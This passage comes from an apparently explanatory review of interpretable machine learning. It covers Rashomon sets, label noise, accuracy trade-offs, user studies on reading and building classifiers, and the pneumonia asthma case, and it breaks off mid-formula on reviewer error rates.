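Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters describe the same crimes in conflicting ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, use the effect to argue that accurate simple models often exist. They define the Rashomon set as all models f in a class F whose training error is within a tolerance θ of the lowest:

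error(f) ≤ lowest error in F + θ.

Suppose the best tree of some fixed depth misclassifies 14 of the 683 WBC samples, and θ is 1%. The Rashomon set then contains every tree of that depth with at most 20 errors. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole class.

The more good models there are, the likelier it is that one of them is simple. Imagine that N readable models are scattered at random through a class with Rashomon ratio R. The chance that at least one of them is in the Rashomon set is about

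1 − (1 − R)^N.

If R is 1%, 459 readable models are enough for a 99% chance. WBC has far more candidates than that. Even before choosing a threshold, there are 84 × 125 = 10,500 possible scores that use three features and whole-number weights from 1 to 5.

Real ratios are far below 1%. Semenova, Rudin and Parr estimated them for 38 tables by sampling trees seven levels deep, and the "large" ones were about 10⁻³⁷%. If good models were scattered at random, finding a readable one at that ratio would take more than 10³⁹ candidates. The ratios are probably this small partly because the class includes trees with nonsensical leaf labels. A full seven-level tree has 128 leaves, so random labels for two classes would match one particular labelling with a probability of 1/2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁷%. A "large" ratio may therefore mean that a fair share of trees predict well once their leaves have sensible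 labels.

A second theorem takes into account that readable models are not scattered at random. Step functions, for example, can follow a smooth curve closely. If every good model has a readable neighbour with almost the same predictions, and a small change in predictions causes only a small change in error, then a sufficiently large Rashomon set must contain several readable models. The paper acknowledges that most of these conditions are hard to verify for the methods and tables used in practice.

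Their experiments support the idea only roughly. On the tables with the largest ratios, logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines all performed within about five points of one another. But the eight WBC models in the hyperblock comparison differed by less than five points. The result makes it plausible that a simple model will not be much less accurate, but it can't show whether the gap is zero or two points.

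Rashomon sets also help define the trade-off precisely. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. Choosing an interpretable model then means losing accuracy. Whether this happens depends on how much error the user tolerates and which models the user can read.

### Noise in the labels

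Some outcomes are partly unpredictable. Whether a released prisoner offends again within two years may depend on finding a job, which no column in the table records. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that such noise leads to simple models in four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's error more variable. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of cases, and chance then flips 20% of the labels. Its error becomes 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23%. The variance of the error on a single case, e(1 − e), rises from 0.048 to 0.177.
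2. More variable errors make the training error a less reliable guide to the error on new cases. In the authors' bound, the main term grows with √(variance/n), so in this example it almost doubles.
3. The analyst notices the problem in cross-validation and chooses a simpler class of models.
4. A larger share of the models in the simpler class are good, because each extra level of a tree adds far more bad trees than good ones.

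The experiments fit these steps. On four real tables, the tree depth that did best in cross-validation fell as the researchers flipped more labels, and so did the best number of boosted trees. On 14 tables, the Rashomon ratio shrank as trees grew from one level to seven. On 12 tables, with depth fixed at four levels, flipping up to a quarter of the labels increased the average number of trees in the Rashomon set.

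*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that the argument holds even if a complex process generated the data, because noise would still force the analyst to simplify. So the success of a three-feature score does not prove that the disease or the crime has three causes.

Semenova and colleagues concede that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. The argument also doesn't show that a simpler model will be readable, since an ensemble cut from 500 boosted trees to 100 is still a black box. It fits COMPAS, the table of defendants, much better than WBC. None of the models predicts rearrest well on COMPAS, but good models are right about 97% of the time on WBC, where overlapping features are a likelier reason for the small gap.

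Wrong labels can also do harm that a simpler model does not repair. Hand supposes that a share δ of each class has the wrong label. If the true odds of a fault are r, the odds in the data are

(r + ε) / (εr + 1), where ε = δ/(1 − δ).

Wrong labels pull the apparent odds towards 1. This doesn't change the best boundary when both kinds of error cost the same, but it does change it for the Scania trucks. At Scania's costs, a mechanic should check a truck when the odds of an air pressure fault exceed 1 in 50, or 0.02. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a truck with true odds of 0.01 appears to have odds of 0.0201, so even a perfectly fitted model would flag it for an unnecessary check.

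### What a restriction costs

A limit on the choice of models can reduce accuracy or improve it. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid defining interpretability. They assume only that someone marks part of a class of models as readable and that the algorithm must choose from that part. They then split the error of the chosen model in two:

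error = approximation error + estimation error.

The approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, the one an algorithm would find with unlimited data. Restricting the class to interpretable models can never reduce this error, since the larger class also contains the best interpretable model. The estimation error is the extra error from choosing a model using limited data. It is often smaller for a restricted class, which has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training data.

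In the usual bound, the estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rows, so a hundred times as many rows cut it to a tenth. The invented figures below show how this can reverse a ranking of classifiers.

| Rows | Error of readable model | Error of unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4% + 1% = 5% | 3% + 3% = 6% |
| 50,000 | 4% + 0.1% = 4.1% | 3% + 0.3% = 3.3% |

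With 500 rows, restricting a model to a readable form gains more accuracy by reducing overfitting than it loses by limiting the patterns the model can represent. With 50,000 rows, overfitting hardly matters, so the gap depends on the difference in approximation error. More rows do not create a gap if a readable model can represent the pattern as well as a black box can.

Clean data is an exception. When the larger class contains an almost perfect model, its estimation error can shrink in inverse proportion to the number of rows rather than to the square root of that number. A black box that can represent the pattern may then need few rows, and a readable model that cannot represent it has no advantage to make up for that.

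The theory also assumes that a model learns only from the table it is being fitted to. Pretraining on millions of other tables could give a tabular foundation model a low estimation error with only a few hundred rows. That may be why such models did well on the smallest tables in the 2026 BeyondArena benchmark, although the benchmark's only interpretable models were linear. Small tables may no longer favour simple models as much as they did when the black boxes were forests and ordinary neural networks.

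A good readable model may also exist but be too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a set of three rules, each a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold. Even if such a rule set classifies every case correctly, no known algorithm can find one efficiently as the number of features grows, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. The rule set can also be written as one long "and" list whose items each join three conditions with "or", and an algorithm can learn that list quickly. But 20 features and their opposites make 40 conditions, which allow 40³ = 64,000 such items, so nobody could read the list. A measured gap may therefore come from failing to find a good readable model, as it does when a greedy algorithm misses a good small tree.

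### Combinations of features

Among readable models, those that add up features separately can lose the most accuracy. Hand admits that simple models fail on patterns such as intertwined spirals or a checkerboard, but says that these are extremely rare in real data. In the rejoinder, he suggests that this is because people put a feature in a table when they expect one class to score higher on it than the other. All nine WBC features are like this, so a sum of a few scores works well. Friedman replies that complex boundaries are common in science and engineering. Hand worked mainly on credit and fraud, and Friedman on different problems, so each may be right about his own field.

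A model can sometimes account for combinations of features without being a black box. Stine worked on a regression model for bankruptcy that predicted much worse without terms for combinations of features. With those terms, it did as well as elaborate trees. It is hard to know which combinations to include and how many features each should contain. Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms*, generated data from 12 formulas, some of which multiply three features together. An EBM limited to pairs of features can't represent such a product exactly.

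Their study found that neural networks did better on smooth formulas and boosted trees did better on formulas with jumps. It compared only black boxes, on 50,000 and 500,000 rows, so it did not measure the accuracy gap. But the shape of the pattern matters in the same way for readable models, so when one is less accurate than a black box, part of the gap is often due to choosing the wrong readable form rather than to readability itself.

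### Raw signals

The gap is clearest when the columns have no meaning of their own. Snyder and colleagues tried hyperblocks on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits in which each of the 784 pixels is a column. After training on 60,000 images, the hyperblock classifier was right on 94.4% of the other 10,000, making about 556 errors. They cite a convolutional neural network from 2012 that reached 99.77%, or about 23 errors. Such a network slides small filters across the whole image, so it can recognise a stroke wherever it occurs. An old linear classifier, with an error rate of 7.6%, made about 760 errors, so the hyperblocks were much closer to the linear classifier than to the network.

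Despite this loss of accuracy, the simplified hyperblock model was not readable. Its 2,534 blocks contained 1.43 million conditions, or more than 560 per block. The blocks need this many because each condition describes so little. A reader learns nothing about the digit from a condition such as "pixel 340 is darker than 0.2", and the condition may fail if the writer starts slightly further to the left.

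Both problems were smaller on the easier task of telling only 2s from 7s. The simplified model needed an average of 44 blocks and 749 conditions, and its cross-validation accuracy was 98.87%. Before simplification it had about 76,000 conditions and an accuracy of 98.28%, so most of the conditions were unnecessary. An earlier, larger hyperblock model reached 99.44% on the same pair of digits. A person can't take in 749 conditions at once, but 17 per block is manageable when checking one decision.

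Better features can remove the difficulty before the classifier is trained. Seeds and the Diagnostic breast cancer table both began as images, which researchers turned into measurements that a short rule can use, such as area and perimeter. But if a neural network produces the measurements, that part of the system is opaque even when the final rule is not. Rudin and colleagues argue that a neural network for raw data can be made much more interpretable without losing accuracy, for instance by comparing an image with known cases. Such a network is still less readable than a rule that someone can work through on paper.

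### Can an analyst predict the gap?

The theories suggest what to look for, but they don't predict the size of the gap for a particular table. Holte recommends a "simplicity-first methodology", which starts with the simplest rules and moves to more complex ones only if the simple ones prove unacceptable. Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest running standard algorithms first, because they are quick, while the search for an optimal readable model can be slow. If several different algorithms perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set is probably large and the search is worth the time. If boosted trees are much more accurate than logistic regression, the table may contain jumps or combinations that a weighted sum misses, and an EBM or an optimal tree is the natural next candidate.

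The same research offers a guide to how large the model should be. On all 52 tables studied, 38 for classification and 14 for regression, training error at first fell as the class of models grew. After a certain point the error hardly changed, and only the Rashomon ratio fell. Models from this turning point often did well on new cases too.

Billa and colleagues tried to pick the best interpretable classifier from a dataset's properties and almost always failed, so an analyst still has to fit several interpretable and non-interpretable models and compare them on the same cases.

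## Can people without technical training read and build these models?

People without technical training can read a small model and work out what it will predict. Noticing its mistakes is harder, and in some experiments people corrected them less when they could see how the model worked. There is less evidence on whether they can build models. Users have drawn good classifiers by hand when the task needed only a few features, but many non-specialists judge a model by its accuracy alone.

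Wagle and Kovalerchuk claim more than this for IVLC, their classifier made of rectangles drawn on plots. They write that end users can carry out every step without a machine-learning expert and that people with no technical background can interpret the result. However, they report no user study. They also concede that end users could not interpret the truck patterns without zooming and averaging, and they did not test whether lay users could read the plots with those aids.

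Self-service classification, which means building or adjusting a classifier without a specialist's help, requires the user to both read a model and make one. Most of the experiments below test only one of these skills.

### Tables, trees and rules

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of presenting a classifier to business students who had never used any of them. The students classified cases from a credit-scoring problem, checked whether a statement was consistent with a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded the students' accuracy, response time and confidence.

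Decision tables did best, specifically those in which every case matches exactly one row. A table for WBC might have four rows, one for each combination of answers to whether cell size is above 2 and whether bare nuclei is above 5, with the class at the end of each row. The reader only has to find the matching row. However, tables can get large, because each additional yes-or-no question can double the number of rows, and eight questions could need 256.

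Other formats did better in other experiments. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes one in which people followed investment strategies better with trees than with tables, and another in which structured text worked better than both for picking out specific conditions. It also cites Lakkaraju and colleagues, who found that people interpreted unordered rule sets faster and more accurately than ordered rule lists.

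*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) also suggests that ordered rules are harder to use. It recruited 70 undergraduates a few weeks into a machine-learning class, and the 66 who passed a screening question about rules used a rule model of credit-card data to predict cases. The one method that joined its rules with "else-if" seemed harder to use than the four with unordered rules, probably because each line depends on the ones before it.

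So there is no single best format, and the ranking probably depends on what the reader has to do. It may also depend on the reader's job. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants compared four versions of financial rules for two datasets. One was a formula that multiplies features together, and the other three were simplifications of it. Between 92% and 100% of the answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction, whichever version people saw. Their preferences differed much more:

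| Preferred version | Finance and risk staff | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% |
| Point-based rule | 29% | 72% |
| Formula | 14% | 10% |

An AI researcher who designs a point score may therefore overestimate how much its users will like the format. The high comprehension scores also need careful interpretation, because saying which way a condition shifts a prediction is easier than calculating the prediction, and the participants were not representative of the general public.

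### What slows a reader down

How far down a decision tree a person has to go to answer a question is a better measure of its readability than the usual count of leaves or rules. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked 69 people, some of them data mining experts and some novices, 98 questions about trees with between 3 and 11 leaves. The participants classified cases, explained classifications, checked statements against the tree, and rated and compared trees. The depth they had to reach to answer the question was the most important influence. A large tree can therefore be easy to use on a case that reaches a leaf early, although the study did not go beyond seven levels.

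In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger test on rule sets. They wrote rules by hand about the food preferences and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. For each question, participants predicted the system's recommendation, checked a recommendation against the rules, or decided whether a changed input would alter the recommendation.

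The researchers varied the length of the rules, the repetition of conditions and the number of defined concepts. A defined concept is a group of conditions that recurs in the rules. For example, a WBC model might define cells as "irregular" if cell size is above 3 or cell shape is above 4, and then use "irregular" in later rules. The table shows the average effect of each change on the time people took to reach a correct answer.

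| Change | Extra seconds, medicine version | Extra seconds, food version |
|---|---|---|
| One more defined concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Concepts named on separate lines, not written into the rules | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Concepts had statistically significant effects in both versions, length in only one, and repetition in neither. Giving a concept its own name and line made people slower, which surprised the researchers because doing so shortens each rule.

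Part of the difference between concepts and lines may come from the study's design, because the reader needed every concept to reach the answer but could skip most of the extra lines. If so, the result agrees with that of Piltaver and colleagues, and readers take longer when there are more steps they can't skip.

None of these changes had a clear effect on how often people were right, but the kind of question did. When people had to say what would happen if one input changed, their odds of answering correctly were between 18% and 69% of their odds on a simple prediction, depending on the experiment. This is a problem for lay users, because a rejected loan applicant or a worried patient is likely to ask what would have to be different.

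The participants were also a selected group. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and kept 367. Nearly all the others had failed to answer three practice questions correctly in either of two attempts. The researchers think many were rushing to collect the payment, so the failures don't show how many people can't follow a rule set. But the accuracy figures apply only to people who could already do the task, most of whom had a university degree.

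IVLC's printed rules have the features that slowed these readers most. The WBC rule refers to fourteen rectangles by codes such as R₁₁, which the reader has to look up in a separate table. Lage and colleagues tested at most five defined concepts, and the three-feature SLIM score for the WBC data has no defined concepts. An IVLC user can also see on the plot whether a line passes through a rectangle. This may well be easier than reading the formula, but none of the work described here has measured it for IVLC.

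### Using a model's predictions

A person can read a model correctly and still use it badly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four online experiments with 3,800 laypeople. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw its formula and others only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, and the researchers chose the models and apartments so that both versions gave almost identical predictions. Differences in behaviour therefore came from the model's presentation.

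The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom had no model. For each of 12 apartments, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best, but on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model as a black box. People with a model estimated prices more accurately than people without one, but on average they would have been more accurate still if they had copied the model's prediction.

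The last two apartments were unusual. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overprices an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not. On an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with a model made worse estimates than people without one, and seeing the formula made the estimates even worse. A second experiment with 750 people and prices a tenth as high gave very similar results.

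In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they met the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then calculated how far each person moved towards its prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who raises their estimate from $1.0 million to $1.2 million when the model predicts $1.4 million has moved half the distance to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the readable two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. This time, people who saw the formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

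This is probably because people who are busy with a formula may overlook what is odd about the apartment, while making an estimate first forces them to look at it. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested this. Those who saw the formula did worse again on unusual apartments, but the disadvantage essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

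These experiments used one kind of model in one domain, and the model predicted prices rather than classes. Something similar could still happen with a short medical score, because a doctor who adds up three WBC scores may not look at the other six.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest three remedies: asking people for their own judgement first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the formula until they ask for it. They also point out that they could design the unusual apartments only because the readable formula showed that extra bathrooms would distort its predictions. A visible rule may therefore help an auditor who has time to look for weaknesses more than a user who has to decide one case after another.

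### Feeling that one understands

People's confidence in a model is a poor guide to any of these abilities. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were more confident in the model's predictions than people with the eight-feature black box, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but the two groups' own estimates were equally far from those predictions. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not significant.

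*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) measured both how people felt about interpretable and black-box models and how well they could use them. It surveyed 168 school staff and 168 people who work in property. The models predicted which students would fail or which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula, and one black box. Some of the black boxes came with SHAP, a post-hoc method that assigns each feature a share of a single prediction.

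Participants predicted each model's output for one student or house and named the model's most important feature. On average, they did about equally well with interpretable and black-box models, but they found the interpretable ones more confusing. Bell and colleagues conclude that black-box models may be as explainable to users as interpretable ones.

The tasks don't fully support that conclusion. Everyone, including people with a black box, received a summary of each feature's importance to the model, and this summary contained the answer to the second task. People with a decision tree often named the feature at the top of the tree instead, which was not always correct. The diagram seems to have distracted them. Bell and colleagues also acknowledge that the wording confused some participants, who looked for the feature that mattered most to the individual case.

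The first task is a better test, but it is imprecise because each person gave only one yes-or-no answer per model. The analysis had 160 answers for each kind of model in each survey. If about 70% of them were right, the margin of error on the difference between two kinds of model would be about ten percentage points either way. The apartment experiment could detect much smaller effects because it collected ten guesses per person on ordinary apartments and measured each in dollars. Both studies show that more information can make people do worse.

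*Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* compares how explainable users found five common algorithms on four datasets, which cover high and low stakes and both classification and regression. Users' perceptions varied with the situation and did not follow the familiar chart in which explainability falls steadily as performance rises. This is good evidence against a fixed ranking of algorithms by perceived explainability. Because the study covers only perceptions, it can't show which algorithms users could predict or correct.

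Model size also has an uncertain effect on how interpretable people find a model. In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked students to compare pairs of tree and rule models. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) cites the result as evidence that people find larger models more interpretable, while Piltaver and colleagues cite it as evidence of the opposite. The 2018 review suggests that prior knowledge matters, since experts may reject an explanation that is too short to fit their experience. For example, a pathologist who has always scored nine features might distrust a WBC rule that uses two, even if it predicts just as well.

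### Drawing a classifier by hand

Users were drawing classifiers long before IVLC. In *Interactive machine learning* (Ware, Frank and colleagues, 2000), users built decision trees on scatter plots without help from a learning algorithm. Weka (2013), a free machine-learning program, includes a version of the tool. The user picks two features to plot and draws a polygon around a group of cases. Cases inside the polygon go down one branch of the tree and the rest go down the other. The user then repeats this on each branch, or hands a difficult branch to an algorithm.

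On WBC, a user could plot cell size against bare nuclei and draw a polygon around the corner where both are low. Because its sides can slant, a single polygon can express a condition such as "cell size plus bare nuclei is below 6", which IVLC would need several rectangles to approximate. However, an irregular polygon is hard to put into words.

Ware and colleagues found that users could often build good classifiers, even when they were not experts on the subject of the data. Users did well on tables where a few features were enough for good predictions. Standard algorithms had the advantage when many features acted in combination, because a pattern that involves three or more features may not be visible in any plot of two.

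This result fits the later experience with IVLC. Wagle and Kovalerchuk used the interactive method on Iris, Seeds and WBC, where a few features carry most of the information, but abandoned it on the truck data. The result also suggests that a drawing tool works best on tables where a short score or a small tree would do well anyway, so the case for drawing has to rest on something other than accuracy. *Interactive machine learning* (2001), the journal version of the work, suggests one possible advantage, that users can build their background knowledge into the model.

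Later tools give the user more help. Sarkar, Jamnik and colleagues (2015) built BrainCel, which adds machine learning to spreadsheets. It shows how confident the model is in its predictions and how well the training examples cover the range of possible inputs. A display like this could help an IVLC user notice a rectangle that is mostly empty. They studied the barriers users met while learning BrainCel and concluded that it supports more complex modelling than an earlier spreadsheet tool did alone.

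*VisRuler* (2021) presents a visual tool for extracting readable rules from random forests and boosted trees. Twelve volunteers watched a video of about 18 minutes, which used the Iris dataset as its example, and then answered questions with the tool. The question that took longest averaged 6.15 minutes, and the answers to it were very accurate. Most usability scores were 6 or higher, and the lowest was 4.67. But every volunteer had at least a master's degree, so the test shows only that well-educated people can learn such a tool quickly.

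### Self-service for doctors and other experts

A year after the IVLC chapter, Kovalerchuk's group published *Interpretable Machine Learning for Self-Service High-Risk Decision-Making* (Recaido and Kovalerchuk, 2022), which focuses on domain experts, such as doctors, instead of lay users in general. It argues that these experts often lack the technical skill to control ordinary machine learning and that a visual tool lets them contribute knowledge missing from the training data. Like the chapter, the paper reports no user study.

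Recaido and Kovalerchuk's method draws each case as a chain of short line segments, one per feature, on a single plot. The feature that best separates two groups comes first and has the steepest angle. On Iris, three hyperblocks cover 140 of the 150 flowers and separate cleanly on petal width. Showing the complete decision tree would take seven plots and eight dividing lines, and Recaido and Kovalerchuk warn that a tree that detailed could overfit.

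In these examples, a decision-tree algorithm found the hyperblocks, identified the features to put first and helped to decide where the dividing lines should go. An expert who started from the finished plot could still reject or move a boundary. The paper's examples don't involve any experts, so whether they would do this well remains an open question.

The paper does show that a person at the screen can usefully pick out hard test cases. On WBC, Recaido and Kovalerchuk drew a box around a region where the classes overlap and set aside 68 samples from it as a hard test. Eight standard models averaged between 94.7% and 97.2% accuracy in ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, but only 79.4% to 86.7% on the hard samples, or 9 to 14 errors each. IVLC reportedly made two errors on all 683 samples, including its own hardest fold. The two hard sets are not identical, but the contrast adds to the suspicion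 that IVLC's rules had already been fitted to the difficult cases.

### What non-specialists overlook

*Grounding Interactive Machine Learning Tool Design in How Non-Experts Actually Build Models* (Yang, Suh and colleagues, 2018) uses interviews and surveys to study how people without formal training build models for their own purposes. The researchers saw potential in this but also several pitfalls. Many non-experts judged a model's performance only by its percentage accuracy, so flawed models went into use. The non-experts also rarely tried to understand how their models worked internally.

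The truck data shows how harmful the first habit could be. A model that never flags an air pressure fault is right on 97.7% of the test trucks, so a user who looked only at that figure would think the model was good.

A drawing tool encourages a related mistake because it shows accuracy on the training data, which a patient user can push close to 100%. The software could hide some cases until the user says the rule is finished, and show the majority baseline and the number of errors of each kind next to the accuracy. Neither safeguard requires the user to know any statistics.

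### When an AI assistant builds the classifier

The model-building studies above date from 2000 to 2022, before people could ask an AI assistant to write and run a whole analysis. Someone with a spreadsheet and no programming skill can now ask an assistant to build a short score, a small tree and an EBM, test them all by nested cross-validation, and state the chosen rule in plain words. This removes much of the original reason for a drawing tool, which was to let people build models without a machine-learning expert. An assistant can also search combinations of three or more features for patterns that no two-dimensional plot would show.

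The user still has to decide which mistakes are serious, whether the labels are right and whether the table resembles future cases. An assistant can raise these questions, but someone has to tell it how a particular hospital or workshop operates. The user also has to judge the finished rule, and the apartment experiments suggest that a clear formula is not enough to make people good at this. A fluent explanation from an assistant might not be enough either, or it might draw attention to unusual cases, as the warning message did.

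Plots remain useful for checking the result. A doctor who doesn't know how to fit a model can still see that a rule has an odd exception, such as the one in IVLC's WBC rule that changes a sample's classification from malignant to benign when its mitoses score rises. The most sensible arrangement may be similar to Weka's but with the roles reversed, so that the assistant proposes a rule and the user inspects it on a plot and overrules it where it makes no sense.

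A direct test would give lay users the same table and a drawing tool, an assistant or both. The researchers would score the resulting classifiers on hidden cases to measure how well users had built them. To measure whether the users understood what they had built, the researchers would ask them to predict the output for new cases and find a few planted errors.

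## When is a less accurate but readable model the better choice?

A less accurate but readable model is the better choice when reading it prevents more harm than its extra errors cause. This is most likely when the accuracy gap is small and the people who check the model know things that are not in the data. For high-stakes decisions, such as bail or hospital treatment, some researchers want readable models to be the default, while others put proven accuracy first.

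### Readable models as the default

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations are too unreliable for such decisions. If an explanation agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are. An explanation can also match the predictions while using different features. For example, the formula for COMPAS, the commercial risk score behind the table of Florida defendants, is secret. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can approximate the scores even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

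Black-box models are also hard to combine with other information. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who can't see the formula may not know to consider it separately. COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin contrasts COMPAS with a rule list that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The list's true and false positive rates on the Florida data were similar to those of COMPAS.

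A readable model can also help its builders improve the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Reading the results exposed errors in the records and false assumptions about them, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In the end, the most accurate models were small ones with meaningful features.

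Rudin's proposed rule is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It would ban a black box from certain high-stakes uses only if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Neither version settles which model a hospital should use when the best readable one is less accurate. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but that was before tabular foundation models outperformed EBMs on benchmarks.

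### Proven accuracy first

The opposing argument starts from medical practice. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they give lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that these drugs work justifies their use. Relying on plausible explanations, however, has sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

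On this view, doctors can rely on a properly tested classifier even if nobody can explain it. Their own judgement is often just as opaque, since an experienced doctor may be unable to say which signs led to a diagnosis. A less accurate model means more missed diseases and unnecessary tests, so anyone who prefers it should have evidence of a benefit that makes up for these errors. Readability may even do harm if it leads people to treat a correlation as a cause and act on it.

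The comparison with drugs also implies a high standard for black boxes. A new drug has to improve patients' health in a trial, whereas most of the classifiers compared so far have only predicted the classes of old records. Those who defend putting accuracy first accept this standard. They would limit each model to the exact task on which it has proved accurate, compare it with current practice in trials on new patients, and keep checking it afterwards.

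Accuracy on old records does not measure a model's effect on patients, because doctors choose the treatment after seeing the prediction. A more accurate model can lead to worse treatment if doctors ignore it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. Both sides could therefore accept a trial that measures patients' health, and they disagree mainly about which model to use until someone runs that trial.

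### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) describes the standard example of an error that people found by reading a model. In the mid-1990s, a US project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

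A less accurate program that learned readable rules found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which greatly lowered their risk. But a hospital that used this pattern to send asthma patients home would put them in serious danger.

The researchers saw the pattern in the rules, not in a neural network as people often say, and inferred that the networks must have learned it too. They knew several ways to correct a network, such as retraining it without asthma patients, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received unusually intensive care. The team therefore chose logistic regression. It had learned the same pattern, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

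Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted GAMs to data from 14,199 of the project's patients. On the test patients, a GAM with ten pair terms had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The original neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, so they were roughly level with the GAM. On these figures, the hospital would have lost little or no accuracy by choosing the readable model.

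The GAM's curves showed the asthma pattern and two similar ones, for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, that had gone unnoticed in the original project. An expert can set such a curve to zero or redraw it. Since each curve averages zero over the training patients, deleting one does not shift the overall level of predicted risk. But the curve for a correlated feature may still reflect part of the effect, so the expert has to check the other curves too.

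Ordinary testing could not have revealed the asthma problem. The test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so a low predicted risk was correct for them, and deleting the asthma curve would probably lower the measured AUC slightly. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unedited model good for health insurers, who need to know how patients fare under current care. The model needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

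The mistake was partly in using these records for the wrong question. Even without reading a model, someone who asked how asthma patients would fare without intensive care could have seen that the data couldn't show this. Reading the model helped because the pattern contradicted what doctors already knew, and it would help less with a wrong pattern that looked plausible. A post-hoc explanation might also have exposed the problem. Rudin discusses a neural network that judged X-rays partly by the word "portable" on the image, and concedes that explaining the black box would also have revealed this.

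The size of a readable model also affects whether an expert can check it for dangerous patterns. The pneumonia GAM has 56 terms, few enough for an expert to check them all. Caruana and colleagues also built a GAM to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It performed about as well as boosted trees (AUC 0.783 against 0.784), but it had more than 4,000 terms. For each of three patients, they showed only the six terms that added most to the predicted risk. Such a list can help a doctor understand one prediction, but doctors can't use it to find every dangerous pattern in the model.

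### How many errors must a reviewer catch?

Suppose a reviewer checks every prediction and can overrule it. Let e_T be the error rate of the transparent model and e_B that of the black box, and let c_T and c_B be the shares of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects. The transparent model leads to fewer wrong decisions if

e_T(1 − c_T) < e_B(1 − c_B).

On WBC, the simplified hyperblocks had an error rate of 3.38% and the random forest 3.09%. If the reviewer catches none of the forest's errors, the hyperblocks come out ahead when

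c_T > 1 − 3.09/3.38 = 8.6%,

or about two of their 23 errors. If the reviewer would catch a quarter of the forest's errors, c_T has to exceed 31%. These thresholds are rough, because the gap itself is only about two errors.

A larger gap is much harder for a reviewer to make up. In the same comparison, the ordinary decision tree made 44 errors and the forest 21, so a reviewer would have to catch more than half of the tree's errors to match the forest. On the handwritten digits, hyperblocks made about 556 errors and a neural network about 23, so the reviewer would have to catch 96% of the hyperblocks' errors to match the network.

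The reviewer may also overrule predictions that were right. If this happens to a share o of the correct predictions, the final error rate is

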